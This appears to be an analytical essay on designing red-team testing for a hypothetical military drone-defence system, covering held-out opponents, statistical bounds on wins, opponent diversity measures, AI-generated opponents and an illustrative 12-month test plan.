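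The US Army's Adaptive Red Team, described in *Adaptive Red Teaming on Developmental Technologies* (Klopfenstein, 2015), took the opposite approach. The Army set it up after Taliban fighters partly overran a small American outpost in Afghanistan in 2009. Every quarter, soldiers used about 25 new technologies in mock missions against a red team of 8 to 15 people. At the end of each day, the red team described its tactics in front of the developers. This is good developmental testing because engineers can start repairs the same evening, but it means that no tactic stays held out for more than a day.

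### What to tell the developer after a loss

Withholding a red team's successful tactic from developers preserves the test but leaves the weakness in place. This is hard to justify if soldiers will soon depend on the system. Detailed feedback also helps developers improve a system in general. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), AI agents that wrote game-playing programs benefited from richer feedback and from replays of matches.

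The tester can choose how much to reveal:

| What the developer learns | What the developer can fix | Can the tester use the opponent again? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the version met the overall standard | Nothing specific | Yes, a few times |
| The score against each unnamed opponent | Little, though it knows that some attack works | Yes, but fewer times |
| Which part of the system failed, such as tracking | A broad class of faults | Only with caution |
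| The full tactic, with recordings | The particular weakness | Only in the regression set |

A held-out opponent stops being useful when a good result against it is no longer evidence about unfamiliar opponents. Revealing its tactic has this effect immediately. Acting on scores against it has the same effect gradually, even if the tactic stays hidden, which is the problem that led statisticians to design the reusable holdout. Scores can be recorded safely if no one acts on them. In the boat contest, Li and colleagues checked every method against five held-out opponents every 40 rounds but did not use the results to choose strategies.

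A developer under pressure to pass will probably act on whatever it learns. A simple rule for a small programme is therefore to use each held-out opponent for only one round of testing whose results the developer sees, and then release everything about it. The developer can use that information to make repairs, and the opponent joins the regression set. The programme will need a steady supply of new opponents.

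Testers can build opponents in related pairs to check how broadly a patch works. One attacker might dive steeply from above two kilometres, while the other arrives at the same height and glides in with its engine off. If the diving attack wins, the tester reveals it but keeps the gliding attack secret. The next test shows whether the patch works against high attackers generally or only against that dive. KataGo's May 2024 version would have passed a retest against the ring attack it had trained on, but it lost to a larger ring.

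Some failures should override the schedule. If an opponent finds a way to make a defence system fire on friendly aircraft, the tester should tell the developer at once and use a spare opponent for the next test.

### What a run of wins can prove

Suppose that an opponent counts as beating the system if more than half of its attacks get through. The tester draws K opponents independently from a pool in which a share p would beat the system. The chance that none of the K does so is (1 − p)^K. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

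p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Opponents tested (K) | Upper bound if none beats the system | Upper bound if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

A system that has held off all ten new opponents it faced could still lose to about a quarter of the pool. Lowering that upper bound to 5% requires holding off 59 out of 59, more opponents than most live programmes could afford.

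The calculation also assumes that the tester can tell who won. An attacker that gets through 60% of the time in the long run has about a 24% chance of getting through at most 10 times in 20 engagements, and the tester would then wrongly record a successful defence. With 200 engagements, which is feasible only in a simulator, the chance of this mistake is well under 1%.

Near-copies among the opponents also weaken the bound. If eight of the ten opponents are variations on one attack, the sample is effectively closer to three opponents than ten, and the bound is closer to 63% than 26%. Opponents chosen because they were available are also not a random sample, so in practice the bound is a rough guide.

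More seriously, an enemy does not choose its tactics at random. If 10% of the pool would beat the system, an enemy who tries five tactics at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one that works. An enemy who reads a leaked test report can use a winning tactic from the first day. The bound limits how common winning tactics are, but their rarity protects the defender only if they are slow or expensive to find.

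The winning tactic may also be missing from the pool. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that beats each of the other three by a small margin. One training method never finds the fourth option if it starts with rock, paper or scissors, because the usual counter to any single option scores more. A player who always chooses the fourth option can therefore beat everyone in a pool that looks complete. A search for the best response to an even mixture of the three would have found it. A red-team manager should therefore ask for attacks on the defence as a whole, as well as better versions of known attacks.

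### Rotating the red team

Rotation means replacing the red team or changing how it fights on a schedule. New people may share the old team's blind spots if they keep its doctrine. Giving the existing team new tactics is cheaper than replacing it, and it worked well in the Squad X game.

Continuity is also valuable. Klopfenstein lists a permanent red-team leader among the improvements to the Army's process, along with more training, better equipment and experts in electronic warfare. The Army wanted the process to be both repeatable and adaptable. One way to achieve both is to keep the leader and the records while changing the people who design the attacks.

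The records matter because a testing programme that drops old opponents can produce systems that beat the newest opponent but lose to earlier ones. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote a series of programs, each designed to beat earlier winners. When each new program had to beat up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%.

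As an archive of opponents grows, each new one has less effect on the average score, so a dangerous one can be hard to notice. If the archive holds 20 opponents, a new one that wins every engagement lowers the average by no more than five points. Test reports should therefore include the worst result as well as the average. Mathieu and colleagues report a robustness score based on an agent's worst match-up, and Lanctot and colleagues subtract each program's heaviest defeat from its average result. Both measures still depend on known opponents, and specially trained opponents can do more damage.

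How often to rotate red teams depends on how fast the enemy changes. The Defense Science Board contrasts software for recognising major combat vehicles, which change slowly, with defences against improvised bombs, where updates may be needed within days or hours. Annual rotation might suit the vehicle software, but drone tactics in Ukraine have changed much faster than once a year.

### Measuring whether opponents are different

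A programme can meet a requirement for five opponents with five versions of the same attack. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that even two hundred opponents that look different may test identical skills. A programme can compare opponents by their origin, behaviour or pattern of wins and losses.

The following example adds two opponents to the earlier drone-defence case. The last three columns give the defence's win rates:

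| Opponent | Origin and behaviour | Before any patch | With a second radar | With sweep time moved to the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual red team, flying at 100 metres | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| B | New contractor and aircraft, flying at 80 metres from another direction | 42% | 88% | 91% |
| C | Usual red team, diving from above two kilometres | 50% | 55% | 30% |

B seems to be a repeat and C new, because B's results are almost the same as A's while C exposes the weakness in the redirected sweep. A quota based on origin would classify them the other way around.

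It is easy to audit who built a red team, and independent builders are less likely to share blind spots, though they can still think alike. Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, mostly from different programmers, and trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 of them. In games between the rest, the network predicted 56% of moves correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, so the unfamiliar programs shared some patterns of play with the familiar ones.

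*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) combines the other two comparisons. Its behavioural measure compares which situations players get into and what they do there. This can mislead because a small change in behaviour sometimes changes the result greatly, as when one wrong turn in a maze leads to a dead end.

Their response measure treats each player's results against a set of opponents as a list of numbers. It then calculates how far a new list is from the nearest weighted mixture of the existing ones:

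response diversity = the smallest value of ‖a − (β₁r₁ + … + βₙrₙ)‖²

Here a is the new list, r₁ to rₙ are the existing lists, and the weights β are at least zero and add up to 1. With only A in the pool, B scores 2² + 2² + 1² = 9, while C scores 10² + 35² + 60² = 4,925. With A and C in the pool, an opponent that splits its flights evenly between their approaches scores zero, because its results are halfway between theirs.

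The response measure can miss a difference that matters later. Radio-guided drones and drones guided by fibre-optic cable may produce identical results against a defence that uses only guns. If the developer adds a jammer, only the radio-guided drones become easier to stop. A tester who had dropped the cable-guided drones as duplicates would not see that the jammer fails against them. It is therefore safer to treat opponents as duplicates only if both their results and their methods are similar.

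Opponents need to be effective as well as different, since a drone that flies in circles is unusual but harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a measure of "effective diversity" based only on the strongest players and how they beat one another. If one player dominates, the measure is zero. Testers can't use the formula directly because red teams don't normally fight one another, but they can apply the same idea by requiring every opponent to beat at least one credible defence, as in the procedure above.

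Near-copies can meet a quota even when nobody intends to cheat. Kumar and colleagues ran their process 96 times from different starting programs. Over time, the code from different runs stayed just as varied, but the programs' results against human-written opponents became more alike. The tendency was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs, but a quota that counted different source code would not have detected it.

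Copies also distort averages. Suppose eight opponents fly low and two fly high against the redirected sweep. With win rates of 90% against the low flyers and 30% against the high ones, the average is 78%, but it falls to 60% if each kind of attack has equal weight. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a rating method that exact copies do not affect. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) addresses near-copies by making similar items share weight, because many earlier protections fail when a copy differs slightly from the original. The user must supply a measure of distance, which is difficult for a red team because whether a drone at 300 metres is more like one at 100 or one at 2,000 depends on the radar.

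### Fresh adversaries with a stated budget

Held-out opponents may miss a weakness that the latest patch created, so a programme also needs new adversaries trained against the patched system, like those trained against KataGo. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for programs that play competitive Pokémon, includes such a test and reports the new opponent's highest win rate. That figure is partly luck, so the tester should rerun the winning attack on new engagements.

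"No successful attack found" means little unless the tester also reports how hard the attackers tried. A useful report would state:

- **Time:** how many people worked on the attack, for how long and with what experience.
- **Access:** whether they could only watch the system, could test attacks on a working copy or had its software.
- **Computing and trials:** how much computing they used and how many simulated and live engagements they ran.

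For example, a tester might report that four specialists spent six weeks with a working copy of the defence, ran 100,000 simulated engagements and never got more than 30% of their drones through. An official can compare that effort with what a particular enemy could manage, though the result does not prove that the defence is secure. Access to a working copy would represent an enemy that has captured one.

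The attackers should also try to beat the unpatched version with the same budget. If they can't, their failure against the patched version may reflect their own limits. At least two teams should work separately, since several of the attackers trained against KataGo got stuck on a poor method. If an attack succeeds in simulation, testers should repeat it in live flights to confirm that it does not depend on an error in the simulator.

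### Opponents generated by AI

Language models could produce varied opponents with much less effort. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues used a small model to write a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs and repeatedly improve it. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 283 of the 294, but each one alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average, which suggests that each had overfitted to its target. Overfitting matters less for a new red-team opponent, which only has to beat the system being tested.

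The method depends on a fast simulator that models the contest accurately. Even then, testing can take considerable time and computation. Li and colleagues needed about 10 hours for each full check against their ten opponents, and made more than 30,000 calls to language models over the project.

Attacks written by one model are unlikely to be independent, so a tester should not count 30 of them as K = 30 without checking their results. A developer can also run the same public model and may get similar attacks. A tester can reduce this risk by using several models, giving them different information and mixing their attacks with human ones. Human-written archives are another source of attacks. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* uses 1,920 programs that people wrote for 12 games, but testers have no comparable public collection of drone tactics.

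### An illustrative 12-month plan

The plan below applies these methods to the hypothetical drone defence. Its numbers are illustrative, not an official standard. It uses 24 opponents: the usual red team, three development opponents, 18 held-out opponents and two fresh-adversary teams. Six independent groups each build three of the held-out opponents. The tester randomly assigns 14 of the 18 to the three looks and keeps four in reserve.

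| Month | Opponents | Live engagements | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual red team, against the unpatched version | 10 | Everything |
| 2–3 | First development opponent | 10 | Everything |
| 4 | Usual red team and two held-out opponents | 30 | Scores, then the full tactics |
| 5–7 | Second development opponent | 10 | Everything |
| 8 | Usual red team and two new held-out opponents | 30 | Scores, then the full tactics |
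| 9 | Third development opponent | 10 | Everything |
| 10–11 | Two fresh-adversary teams, against the frozen final version | 20 | Nothing yet |
| 12 | Usual red team and ten new held-out opponents | 110 | Scores, then the full tactics after the decision |

Testers also run 200 simulated engagements between each opponent and every version it is used to test, and they check the simulator against the live flights. They simulate the unpatched version against the final ten opponents to provide a baseline for the gap. The held-out opponents from months 4 and 8 join the regression set once the developer knows their tactics.

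Suppose the simulated win rates are as follows:

| Version | Usual red team | Average over the final ten | Opponent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

The year's patches added 50 points against the usual red team and 10 against new opponents, so a fifth of the improvement carried over. The system is better, but 90% would be a misleading forecast. If one of the ten held-out opponents gets 60% of its drones through, the upper bound on the share of the pool that would beat the system is 39%. The bound could be higher, because opponents from the same group may resemble one another.

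If a fresh adversary also gets most of its drones through, the official has to weigh that result separately, since a good average does not offset it. Fielding the system might still be reasonable if the existing defence is worse. The crews would need to know about the successful attack, and the developer would need to start on a repair. The repaired version would need to be tested against new held-out opponents, because the final ten have already been used.

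The plan uses 230 live engagements, roughly 8 to 15 times as many as the September 2026 Falcon Peak exercise. A programme could cut the total to 160 by flying only the three most damaging of the final ten opponents and testing the other seven in simulation. A programme with only three held-out opponents would get a very weak bound, but it could still discover severe overfitting, which a single match revealed in air hockey.

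Several programmes could share the cost of building opponents by using a common library. But a contractor working on two programmes might learn a tactic in one test and prepare for it in the other, so the library's managers would have to track what each contractor had seen.

If the details of the defence are classified, many universities and start-ups cannot work as fresh adversaries, although they could still build held-out opponents from a general description of the mission. Successful tactics will probably have to stay secret too. A government could still publish the number of opponents, how many independent groups built them, how many times the developer saw the results and what budget the fresh adversaries used, because these figures would not reveal how to attack the system.
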